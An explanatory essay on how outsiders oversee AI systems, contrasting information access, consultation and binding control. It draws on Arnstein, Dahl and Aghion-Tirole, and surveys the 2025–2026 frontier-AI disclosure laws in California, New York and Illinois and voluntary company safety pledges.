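# Transparency, consultation and binding control in the oversight of AI systems

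## Who oversees AI systems, and by what means

Oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means checks on it by people outside the team that runs it. The overseer can be a regulator, an auditor, a company's board, a trade union, a citizens' panel or a single member of the public. Their powers vary widely. A patient may read that a hospital uses AI to rank its waiting list and have nobody to complain to, while a data protection authority can ban a chatbot nationwide.

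Most outside oversight of AI systems takes one of three forms. Information access lets an overseer learn something about the system. In consultation, decision-makers ask for the overseer's view but are free to ignore it. Under binding control, the overseer makes decisions that the organisation running the system must obey. People use "oversight" and "accountability" for all three, so they can easily mistake a promise of one for a promise of another.

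### Models and systems

An AI model is one part of an AI system, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no consistent boundary between the terms. For present-day AI, they propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that uses them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. In early 2023, for example, ChatGPT was a system that contained the model GPT-3.5.

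The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, makes the same distinction between models and systems. Under its Recital 97, a model becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, usually have an interface, so the European Commission typically treats them as systems.

The boundary drawn around an AI system affects how far an overseer's demand goes. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT in Italy over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosure mechanisms. Sun and colleagues point out that the ban applied to the service, and that the remedies did not address the disputed data that the model may already have absorbed.

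### The parties

An invented example makes the parties easier to tell apart. A city wants to catch mistaken and fraudulent claims for the housing benefit it pays. Its benefits office licenses a language model from a company and builds a system around it. The system reads every claim and gives it a risk score from 0 to 100. If the score is above 70, payment stops until an investigator has looked at the claim.

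The city is fictional, but the situation is realistic. The Dutch tax authority used a learning algorithm to help assess childcare benefit claims, and the algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Officials told families who challenged the result that they could not see the algorithm's inputs.

The company that built and trained the model is the developer. The city is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system on or for other people. One organisation can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the AI Act's list of definitions, has "provider" as its nearest term to developer, and this also covers a body that puts a system into service under its own name. The city assembled its own system, so it would probably count as a provider as well as a deployer.

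Courts can end up deciding who is responsible for an AI system's behaviour. Sun and colleagues describe the case of AlienChat, a Chinese application whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material. The court held the developers at fault rather than the maker of the underlying model, because parts of the application outside the model had led it to produce the material.

A regulator is a public body with legal powers over developers or deployers. An auditor is an outside specialist who examines a system, or an organisation's safety practices, and reports findings that others may or may not be required to act on. Other overseers are more closely involved with the system, such as the developer's board, a union of city caseworkers, or an agency that owns records the system needs.

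Affected people are those whose lives or work the system changes, whether or not they use it. A claimant in the city, for example, never logs in to anything, but sends a form and some weeks later doesn't receive the rent money. Legal texts can easily leave such people out. The European Commission's list defines 68 terms, including "importer" and "floating-point operation", but not "affected persons", which it mentions in passing under AI literacy.

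### The points at which a system can change

If one of these parties objects and gets its way, something specific has to become different. The main possibilities are these.

| Point of change | What it is | Who can change it | A change in the benefits example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text or records from which the model learns | The developer, or a deployer that trains the model further | Leave out old fraud findings that a court later overturned |
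| Written rules | A document of principles that the developer trains the model to follow | The developer | Add a rule against guessing ethnic origin from a name |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before every task | Usually whoever builds the system | Stop counting a missed appointment as a sign of fraud |
| Safeguards | Filters on inputs and outputs, and human checks around them | Developer and deployer | Require a caseworker's signature before any payment stops |
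| Access | Who may use the system or see its outputs, and for what | Developer and deployer | Keep the scores away from the police |
| Release and withdrawal | Whether the system goes into use, and whether it stays there | Developer and deployer | Switch the system off and go back to manual checks |

Written rules are the least familiar means of oversight. Anthropic, for example, trains its model Claude on a document it calls a constitution. System prompts are also written rules. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of users' views on system prompts, draws on earlier research to argue that they matter because most users never change a default setting, so whoever writes the default largely determines how the system behaves.

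The rows differ in how much effort and time a change takes. The city can rewrite its system prompt in an afternoon, but it cannot change the training data of a model that it licenses. Even the developer cannot quickly change the effect of that data, since a model's parameters usually stay fixed after deployment and a correction takes effect only after more training. A resident who objects to the 70-point threshold can take the complaint to the city, but one who suspects that the model learned a prejudice from its training data would need to approach the developer, which may never have heard of the city's benefits office.

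EU law distinguishes between the "withdrawal" and "recall" of an AI system. A withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while a recall takes a system back from deployers or disables it. Both are much easier when the developer runs the model on its own computers than when it has published the parameters for anyone to download, because it cannot retrieve the downloaded copies.

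### Information access, consultation and binding control

Suppose the city publishes a description of the scoring system on its website, listing the records the system uses, the threshold of 70, and how many payments the system stopped last year. Residents now have information access. Letting a university test the system with made-up claims would give them deeper access. Either way, they may learn something damaging, for instance that investigators cleared four out of five of the people whose payments had stopped. The city could still leave the system unchanged.

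The information may still have an effect, but only if somebody else acts on it. A newspaper may use it to embarrass a mayor, or a claimant's lawyer may find grounds for a lawsuit in it. How often that happens is an empirical question and depends heavily on whether anybody with power reads the information.

Suppose the council holds a public hearing before it renews the licence, and any resident may speak for three minutes. Forty residents speak, and most of them ask for a threshold of 90. The council keeps it at 70. This is consultation, so the council has broken no rule. It may have learned something and may have changed its mind on some smaller point, but the decision was always its own.

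The body that runs a consultation normally also chooses its question. A hearing might cover the wording of the letter that claimants receive, with the use of scores already settled. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) describes this problem in consultations run by AI companies, where the company decides which matters are open for comment and which recommendations count as feasible, and can keep contentious matters off the agenda, intentionally or not. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) proposes judging participation by whether the risks that participants raise lead to changes in the system's design or to the suspension or end of its use.

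Finally, suppose the city's charter lets residents call a vote on the system. If a majority votes against it, the benefits office must switch it off, and a court will enforce the result if the office refuses. Residents then have binding control, which by definition includes a means of enforcement. Without one, the council could treat the vote as advice.

This form of binding control is a veto, which lets residents stop the system but not choose what replaces it. After losing the vote, the city might return to manual checks or buy another scoring system that is no better. A regulator that could order a threshold of 90 would have broader binding control, because it could choose the outcome.

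Binding control does not guarantee transparency or consultation. Residents could have a binding vote on a system without receiving a description of it, and would then have to vote without reliable information. Control over one decision also does not extend to others. The charter gives residents a vote on whether the city uses the system, but not on the model's training data, its written rules, or what the developer sells to other cities. A claim that "the public has control" of an AI system is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which decisions the public controls.

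### Where the distinction comes from

In the 1960s, critics of town planning debated the difference between listening to residents and sharing power with them. Jane Jacobs attacked large redevelopment schemes in American cities because the experts behind them ignored what residents knew. The French theorist Henri Lefebvre argued for a collective "right to the city", the right of inhabitants to shape the place they live in. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of participation on a ladder from manipulation to citizen control. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply these ideas to AI and argue for a "right to AI". In their reading of the evidence, AI projects usually inform or consult their users at best and rarely share decisions with them.

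Research on government accountability reached a similar conclusion. The Dutch scholar Mark Bovens argues that transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient. Somebody must also be able to question the official and judge the answers, and the official must face possible consequences.

In the 2010s, many proposals for overseeing algorithms called for opening the "black box", on the assumption that people who could see inside an algorithm could also govern it. *Seeing without knowing*, an article in the journal *New Media & Society*, disputes this assumption and sets out ten limits of transparency as a way of holding algorithms to account. *Transparent to whom?* (2018) adds that disclosure achieves nothing without a critical audience, meaning people able and willing to examine what they receive. Disclosure is still useful, because regulators cannot act on defects they have no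 means of finding, and residents with a veto need information to decide when to use it.

### The position in late 2026

Outsiders have recently gained mostly information. The laws on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, according to Edinger's *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026).

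Companies have made pledges alongside the laws. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic joined a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Duball's article is headlined *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, but outsiders cannot enforce a moral obligation.

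Dates followed in December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December, with no deadline for the auditors to finish. By 31 January 2027 each company will "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors will presumably get some access to information. The board committee is the only body on the list that might have binding control, because a board can overrule a company's managers, but the companies have promised only to try to convene it.

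Other pledges have the same weakness. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety, a French initiative, and promised shutdown mechanisms. The French group CeSIA objected that the text lacks means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). A shutdown mechanism allows a system to be withdrawn, but it helps an overseer only if the overseer has the authority to order its use. In early December, several of the same companies also signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments to "responsible development" that LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, traces to a meeting with King Charles III.

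The information disclosed about AI systems serves some people better than others. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers. All three groups wanted much the same from transparency, chiefly accuracy and privacy, but 53% of the builders said that current practice reflects their needs very well, compared with 49% of the policymakers and 28% of the users. The sample came partly from an online research platform and partly from the researchers' own contacts, so the exact figures are uncertain, but recruitment alone probably does not explain the 25-point gap between builders and users. The survey also had no group for people who are subject to an AI system but do not use one, like every claimant in the invented city.

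## How to tell whether an overseer has power

An overseer may have access to information about an AI system, a right to be consulted, or binding control over the people who run it. These formal rights alone do not show how much the overseer influences decisions. A city council may adopt nearly everything that residents ask for at a hearing it was free to ignore, and a regulator that can ban a system may approve every application it receives. Political scientists and economists have studied this difference between formal rights and actual influence since the 1950s, mostly in town halls, legislatures and companies.

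### Ranking participation

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) defined participation as a redistribution of power. Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods in American cities, and took many of her examples from it. Her ladder has eight rungs, ordered by how much power citizens have to determine the final plan.

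| Rung | What officials offer | An example from the 1960s |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Seats on a committee that exists to win residents' support | Neighbourhood councils sign for a new service centre, unaware that it will only refer people to the old agencies |
| 2. Therapy | Activities meant to correct the residents themselves | A father complains that a hospital sent his dying baby home, and a local agency invites him to child-care sessions |
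| 3. Informing | Facts, with no channel for reply or negotiation | A Providence official explains in technical language why a white district gets four playgrounds and a black one two |
| 4. Consultation | A hearing or survey, with no assurance that anybody will use the answers | New Haven officials ask 300 residents for a show of hands on whether they favour a health clinic |
| 5. Placation | A few seats or an advisory role, while officials keep the decision | Hand-picked poor residents join a board on which others hold the majority |
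| 6. Partnership | Shared decisions, under rules that neither side can change alone | Philadelphia residents win 5 of 11 committee seats and the right to negotiate over plans before the city council sees them |
| 7. Delegated power | A majority of votes, or a veto, over a particular programme | A New Haven neighbourhood corporation holds 11 of 21 board seats and $110,000 of a $117,000 planning grant |
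| 8. Citizen control | Full charge of policy and management | A Harlem board runs a metal foundry and prepares to open two supermarkets |

Arnstein called manipulation and therapy "nonparticipation". She called informing, consultation and placation "tokenism", because officials could listen and then carry on as before. Binding control begins around partnership, though a partner still has to negotiate.

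Some of Arnstein's own cases fit her ranking badly. Planners in Denver assumed that residents who paid high prices in local shops needed consumer education. The residents replied that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the planners dropped the classes in favour of new credit institutions. Consultation changed the plan there, but residents who held a majority on a Model Cities board still needed the city council's approval under federal law, so Arnstein concluded that no Model City had reached citizen control.

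She acknowledged the ladder's limits. Real programmes might need 150 rungs, neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc, and the ladder leaves out the obstacles to climbing it, such as racism among officials or poor organisation among residents. She also listed the arguments against community control: it could fragment public services, cost more, clash with professional standards, give local opportunists an opening, and leave residents with an institution they don't have enough money to run. She replied that the advocates of control had seen every other remedy fail.

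AI researchers still build on the ladder. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) reduces it to informedness, consent and agency, and *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) discusses it alongside a four-tier model of public rights over AI.

Fung (2006), in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, valued Arnstein's ladder as a corrective to naive enthusiasm but called it "obsolete and defective" as a tool of analysis. His main complaint was that it combines a description of how much influence people have with a judgement that more is better, when in some settings an advisory role suits the public better than control. He replaced the single scale with three dimensions that can vary separately.

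- **Who takes part.** A meeting can be open to everyone, recruit people who rarely attend, or draw its members at random. It can also consist of unpaid residents with a strong interest in the matter, or of paid representatives of organised groups.
- **How they communicate and decide.** People may only listen, state their preferences, or develop them through discussion. Where the group has to reach a decision, members may bargain and vote, or deliberate towards agreement. Often experts decide without them.
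- **How much authority they have.** At the low end, taking part benefits only the participants. Above that, a forum may sway public opinion, advise officials, govern jointly with them, or decide directly.

A typical public hearing is open to all, consists mostly of listening, and produces advice. A randomly chosen citizens' jury may have no more authority than the hearing, but its members represent the public better and have thought harder about the question. Both would be on the consultation rung of the ladder.

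Fung then asked which design suits which problem. Good advice may be enough when officials have lost touch with public opinion. Officials in a small Idaho town used facilitated discussion groups to build agreement on school funding, and the groups did not need formal power. But officials who benefit from an unfair arrangement can be expected to ignore advice, so participants need direct authority. His example is Porto Alegre in Brazil, where neighbourhood assemblies took over decisions on the city's capital budget after 1989. The share of neighbourhoods with running water rose from 75% to 98%, and sewer coverage rose from 45% to 98%.

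These are before-and-after figures, so they cannot isolate the assemblies' effect. The party that created the assemblies had won office promising to empower community organisations, and it wanted to move spending to poorer districts. It might have laid many of the same pipes without the assemblies.

### Answerability and enforcement

Research on accountability covers what happens after an official or a company has acted. The political scientist Andreas Schedler divided accountability into answerability and enforcement. Answerability is the obligation of people in power to inform others and justify their decisions, and enforcement is the capacity to punish people in power for misconduct.

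*Analysing and Assessing Public Accountability* (Bovens, 2006) defines accountability narrowly enough for researchers to check whether real institutions have it. Bovens complained that the word had become a term of praise, so broad that nobody could establish whether an organisation was accountable. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office, in which the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face formal or informal consequences.

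Suppose the law requires the benefits office in the invented city to answer residents' proposals within 30 days. Residents ask for a threshold of 90, and on day 29 the office replies that 70 works well. The office has met its duty to respond. Residents have answerability, and may be able to use the reply against the office later, but enforcement requires someone who can penalise a bad answer or overturn the decision.

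Under Bovens's definition, a forum also holds the actor to account for past conduct, so a court might fine the city for unlawfully stopping payments without ever having had the power to prevent it. The prospect of a fine can still restrain the city beforehand.

How much enforcement matters in practice is less settled than the definitions imply. *Social Accountability and the Effectiveness of Sanctions* (2022), a review of 35 cases by the World Bank's Global Partnership for Social Accountability, found little empirical evidence that sanctions were the key to change. Officials also responded to the threat of punishment, lawsuits and public shaming. This is evidence against the view that only harsh penalties work, although a threat is usually effective only if someone can carry it out.

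### Counterfactual influence

A developer can answer every question, pay every fine and still build what it always meant to build, so detecting an overseer's influence requires comparing what the developer did with what it would have done otherwise. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl defined power by this comparison, writing that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not have done anyway. A police officer who diverts drivers down a side street has power over them, but a man who stands on a street corner and commands them to keep right does not, because they would have kept right anyway.

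Dahl measured power as a difference between two probabilities. Suppose a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from his professor leaves the chance at 1%, but a threat to fail him raises it to 99%. The professor's power over the student's reading by means of that threat is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Dahl insisted on naming the means and the response, because the same professor may have no power over what the student eats.

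Applied to oversight, the measure is:

**Counterfactual influence = P(change given objection) − P(change given no objection)**

Suppose a panel of outsiders reviews 100 proposals from a developer in a year. It objects to 40, and the developer changes 10 of them, a rate of 0.25. The developer also changes 12 of the other 60, a rate of 0.20. The panel's estimated influence is 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05. The developer could truthfully announce that it had revised a quarter of the proposals the panel objected to. But at the 0.20 rate, it would have changed 8 of those 40 anyway, so the panel's objections account for about two changes.

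With so few proposals, chance alone could produce a gap of this size. A conventional 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.12 to 0.22.

A larger sample would not remove selection bias, which arises because the panel chooses where to object. The same records are consistent with different levels of influence. The panel may object mainly to careless drafts, whose faults the developer's own staff would have caught. If 10 of the 40 would have changed without an objection, the panel's true influence on them is zero. Or the panel may have little time and save its objections for the features the developer most wants to keep. If only 2 of those 40 would have changed without an objection, the comparison rate is 0.05 and the panel's influence is 0.20.

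An experiment could test whether a panel's objections change what a developer does. The panel would privately record its view of every proposal, and a coin toss would decide which of its objections reached the developer. Because the delivered and withheld objections would concern similar proposals, a difference in how often the developer changed those proposals would be evidence of the panel's influence. However, a panel might reasonably refuse to withhold a serious warning, and a developer that learned from one objection might correct related proposals too, which would shrink the measured difference. A weaker but easier method is to keep dated copies of the developer's plans from before the panel met, which would show whether the developer had already planned a change. Dahl's first condition for A to have power over B was that A's action must come before B's response. He imagined a company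 president whose every new policy wins immediate compliance, until an investigator finds that the head of sales had suggested each policy first.

"Change" should also mean only change towards what the overseer requested. If a panel asks for a stronger filter and an irritated developer weakens it, the developer has changed the system, but the panel has not got its way. Under this definition, a negative result means that objections make the requested change less likely. Dahl allowed for such negative power, as when a father's request to mow the lawn reliably sends his son swimming.

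### Agreement, silence and the agenda

If a panel approves all 100 proposals, the formula cannot be applied because there are no objections to follow up. The panel's members may sincerely like the proposals, or they may have learned to guess what the developer wants. Readers cannot tell which is true from a report that the panel and developer agreed 100% of the time.

Dahl met the same difficulty when he and two colleagues ranked 34 American senators by their influence on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. The records showed how senators voted but not what they did beforehand. A senator who took no position, guessed how the majority would vote and voted with it would therefore have ranked at the top. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon, and remarked that in such a case the Senate has power over the senator. To tell whether high agreement reflects influence, one has to find out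 what each side wanted before the other spoke and what happened when they differed.

An unused veto can look weaker than it is. Suppose a developer drafts 20 features and knows that its board would veto 8 of them. It drops those 8 and submits the other 12, which the board approves. The minutes show 12 approvals and no vetoes, just as they would if the board approved everything automatically. Political scientists use the term "anticipated reactions" for the way people adjust to what they expect an overseer to do.

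The definition can handle the case if the comparison is with a world in which the board has no veto, because the developer was responding to the veto's existence, not to an objection. If the developer would have released all 8 features without the veto, the board's influence over them is 1. If it would have dropped 6 of the 8 anyway for commercial reasons, the influence is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. This fits Dahl's scheme, because he counted a president's veto as a base of power and the threat of using it as a means. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, an essay comparing formal definitions, also discusses a view of power as the ability to restrict the range of outcomes, which describes a veto well.

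A board that never uses its veto may still have power if the developer drops plans it expects the board to reject. This could be claimed of any unused veto, so it is an easy excuse for a weak overseer. Anyone who makes the claim should be able to show abandoned drafts, internal messages about what the board would accept, or a change in the developer's behaviour when the board gained its veto.

An overseer can prevail on every issue it is allowed to consider and still have no influence over the others. A residents' panel, for example, might have an influence close to 1 over the wording of letters and none over the use of scores. In the 1960s the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that power includes the ability to keep issues from coming up for decision, and that a study of recorded decisions will miss this ability.

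People can lose control of the agenda without noticing. Arnstein described surveys in which poor mothers ranked small playgrounds as their top wish. Most of them did not know what else they could have asked for, and she suspected that they would have ranked their wishes differently if they had known free health insurance was an option. An official who built the playgrounds could have claimed that the public had chosen them. Bogiatzis-Gibbons objects in *Beyond Individual Accountability* that most AI accountability schemes do not address whether AI should be used at all in a field such as child protection.

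A figure for influence covers only the issues that reach the agenda, but the same formula can measure influence over the agenda itself, as how much more likely an issue is to come up for decision because the overseer asked for it. The residents' panel may score 0.9 on wording and 0 on adding new topics. An average would hide the 0, which is the more important figure. Dahl warned that no general scale can combine power over different kinds of response, so an assessment should give each figure separately, beside the decision it concerns.

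### Formal and real authority

Dahl's measure can show that one overseer has more influence than another, but not why. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) offers an explanation based on information. It separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. For example, shareholders have formal rights over a company's directors, but executives who know the business better may control the result.

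Their model has a superior and a subordinate, who can represent the overseer and the developer. Several possible projects look alike at the start, but each has a different value for each side, and some would be disastrous. The model then proceeds in four steps.

1. A law or contract gives one side the right to decide.
2. Each side investigates. The overseer learns the value of every project with probability *E* and otherwise learns nothing. The developer does the same with probability *e*.
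3. The side without the right to decide may recommend a project.
4. The side with the right to decide picks a project, or none.

Suppose the overseer has the right to decide. If it is informed, it picks its favourite project regardless of the developer's opinion. If it is uninformed, choosing for itself would risk a disaster, while the developer's favourite is worth something to it on average, so it approves whatever an informed developer recommends. The overseer is informed, and so settles the outcome, with probability *E*. With probability (1 − *E*)*e*, only the developer is informed, and the overseer approves its choice.

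If the developer holds the right instead, it picks its own favourite when informed and takes advice only when uninformed, so the overseer settles the outcome with probability (1 − *e*)*E*. The results below assume that the developer is informed with probability 0.9.

| Who has the right to decide | *E* | Overseer's choice prevails | Developer's choice prevails | Nothing goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
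| Overseer | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Overseer | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Developer | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Developer | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

Raising *E* from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 0.6 to the overseer's chance of settling the matter if it has the right to decide, but only 0.06 if it does not. The right to decide also adds little without information. An overseer with *E* = 0.2 gains only 0.18 from acquiring the right, and mostly approves what the developer proposes. At *E* = 0.8, the same right adds 0.72. In general, the right adds *E* × *e*, the probability that both sides are informed, because it affects whose preference wins only when both are.

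An overseer can settle a decision without changing its outcome. Suppose the two sides have a 50% chance of preferring the same project. With *E* = 0.8 and the right to decide, the overseer settles 80% of decisions. In 72% of all cases the developer is also informed, and half the time both would choose the same project, so the overseer changes the outcome in 36% of cases. In another 8% the developer has no project to offer, and the overseer supplies one. The overseer therefore changes 44% of outcomes compared with a developer acting alone. This is the quantity closest to counterfactual influence, and it shrinks as the two sides' interests converge.

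The table holds the developer's knowledge at 0.9, but in Aghion and Tirole's model both sides choose how hard to investigate. A developer that expects the overseer to overrule it has less reason to search for good projects, so *e* falls as *E* rises. An organisation may therefore accept some loss of control and leave decisions with the better-placed party to encourage initiative. Superiors also lose real authority when they have too many decisions to supervise or too little time for each. Company directors who don't look into the annual report until it arrives can usually only approve it.

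Giving the overseer the right to decide can reduce what it learns. In the model, a developer that keeps the decision always gains from helping the overseer investigate, because it may receive a useful suggestion and can ignore a bad one. If the developer must obey, however, an informed overseer may overrule it, so it volunteers information only if the overseer's favourite project would give it a larger share of its maximum benefit than *e*, its own chance of being informed. At *e* = 0.9, the project would have to give the developer more than 90% of its maximum benefit. That will rarely happen when a developer and a regulator have sharply different aims, which is an argument for combining binding control with compulsory disclosure.

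### Where the model stops fitting

In the model, the overseer knows either everything or nothing, whereas a real auditor may understand a system's error rates and know nothing about its training data. The model also assumes that the overseer can run its own investigation. If the developer decides which tests an auditor may run, *E* is partly the developer's choice, and an overseer with full formal authority can remain uninformed however hard it works.

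The figure of 0.1 × *E* for advice assumes that an uninformed developer will adopt a good suggestion. A stubborn developer may not, in which case advice achieves nothing. But an adviser who can embarrass the developer publicly may change its decisions more often than in the model, even when the developer knows exactly what it wants.

The prediction that an uninformed overseer will approve almost anything assumes that the developer's favourite project is always better for the overseer than no project. That is plausible for a manager overseeing a loyal division, but much less so for a regulator facing a system that might harm the public. Aghion and Tirole give an example in which one of the relevant projects would leave the superior worse off. An uninformed superior can then withhold approval until the subordinate proves that its proposal is not the harmful one. Formal authority is therefore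 useful even to an uninformed superior, provided the superior can verify the proof. A medicines regulator that approves nothing without trial data is in roughly this position.

The same assumption matters for a veto. The overseer in the model can choose any project, but an overseer with a veto can only accept or refuse what the developer proposes. If every proposal is better than no project, even a fully informed overseer has no reason to refuse one, unless it can convince the developer that it will keep refusing until it gets a better one. A veto gives the overseer more power when some proposals are worse than no project and the overseer can identify them, or can make the developer show that a proposal is not one of them.

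## Disclosure laws: what AI companies must publish

A disclosure law requires a developer or deployer to publish or report information. In terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, it makes an overseer more likely to be informed but doesn't change who has the right to decide. California, New York and Illinois now have such laws for frontier models. New York City has enforced one for hiring software since 2023, long enough for researchers and state auditors to check how well it works.

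### What the three state laws require

California's law followed Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful models. That bill would have required safety tests, yearly audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Newsom then convened a group of experts, who set out their principles in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) under the motto "trust but verify". SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, put the group's recommendations into law. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the law's approach "very light-touch".

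The statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer, but most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose yearly revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies.

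A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes from control. The law does not cover harm that builds up over many small decisions, such as wrongly stopped benefit payments.

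A developer that releases a new frontier model must also publish a report on it. Every report must give the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

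Other information goes only to the state. Developers report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These reports are exempt from public records requests. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) points out that the California and New York laws leave companies much discretion over what the internal-use reports contain.

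SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. If a covered employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. An engineer in another team who notices something alarming has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

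New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was at first stricter than California's law. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, removed the ban on risky releases and made the act similar to California's.

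New York's RAISE Act still differs from California's law in some ways. Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report an incident, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules, and Government Technology reports that the office will assess large developers and publish its findings annually. The office will share enforcement with the Attorney General, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Enforcement will begin in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

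Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as using the same template, with stronger duties on companies to handle whistleblowers' reports internally. Incident reports go to both the state's emergency agency and its Attorney General (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). Only the Attorney General can enforce the law. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

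| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties a year later |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General and a financial services office | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
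| Must publish a plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must follow the plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State can reject a plan as too weak | No | No, but the office can write rules | No, but outside auditors will check compliance |

### Publishing a plan, following it and having it judged

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model for the ability to help build a biological weapon, and to withhold any model that scores above 60. If it then releases a model that scored 70, it has broken the law, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty. Before 2026, a company that broke the same promise would usually have faced only bad publicity.

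But the company could have written 90 instead of 60. The statute requires a framework to address ten subjects, including thresholds, cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors, but it does not say how strict the thresholds must be. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, and no official has the power to reject the justification. Moses notes that no California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

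The state has binding control over whether a developer keeps its promises, but hardly any over what the developer promises, which gives companies a reason to promise less. A precise threshold can become evidence against the company that wrote it, whereas a commitment to "consider appropriate mitigations" is almost impossible to break. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who makes the decision. The law evidently hasn't fixed this vagueness, but these gaps don't show that the law caused it, since companies also wrote vague frameworks before the law.

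The penalties are also small. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company that counts as large. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they too must publish model reports and report incidents.

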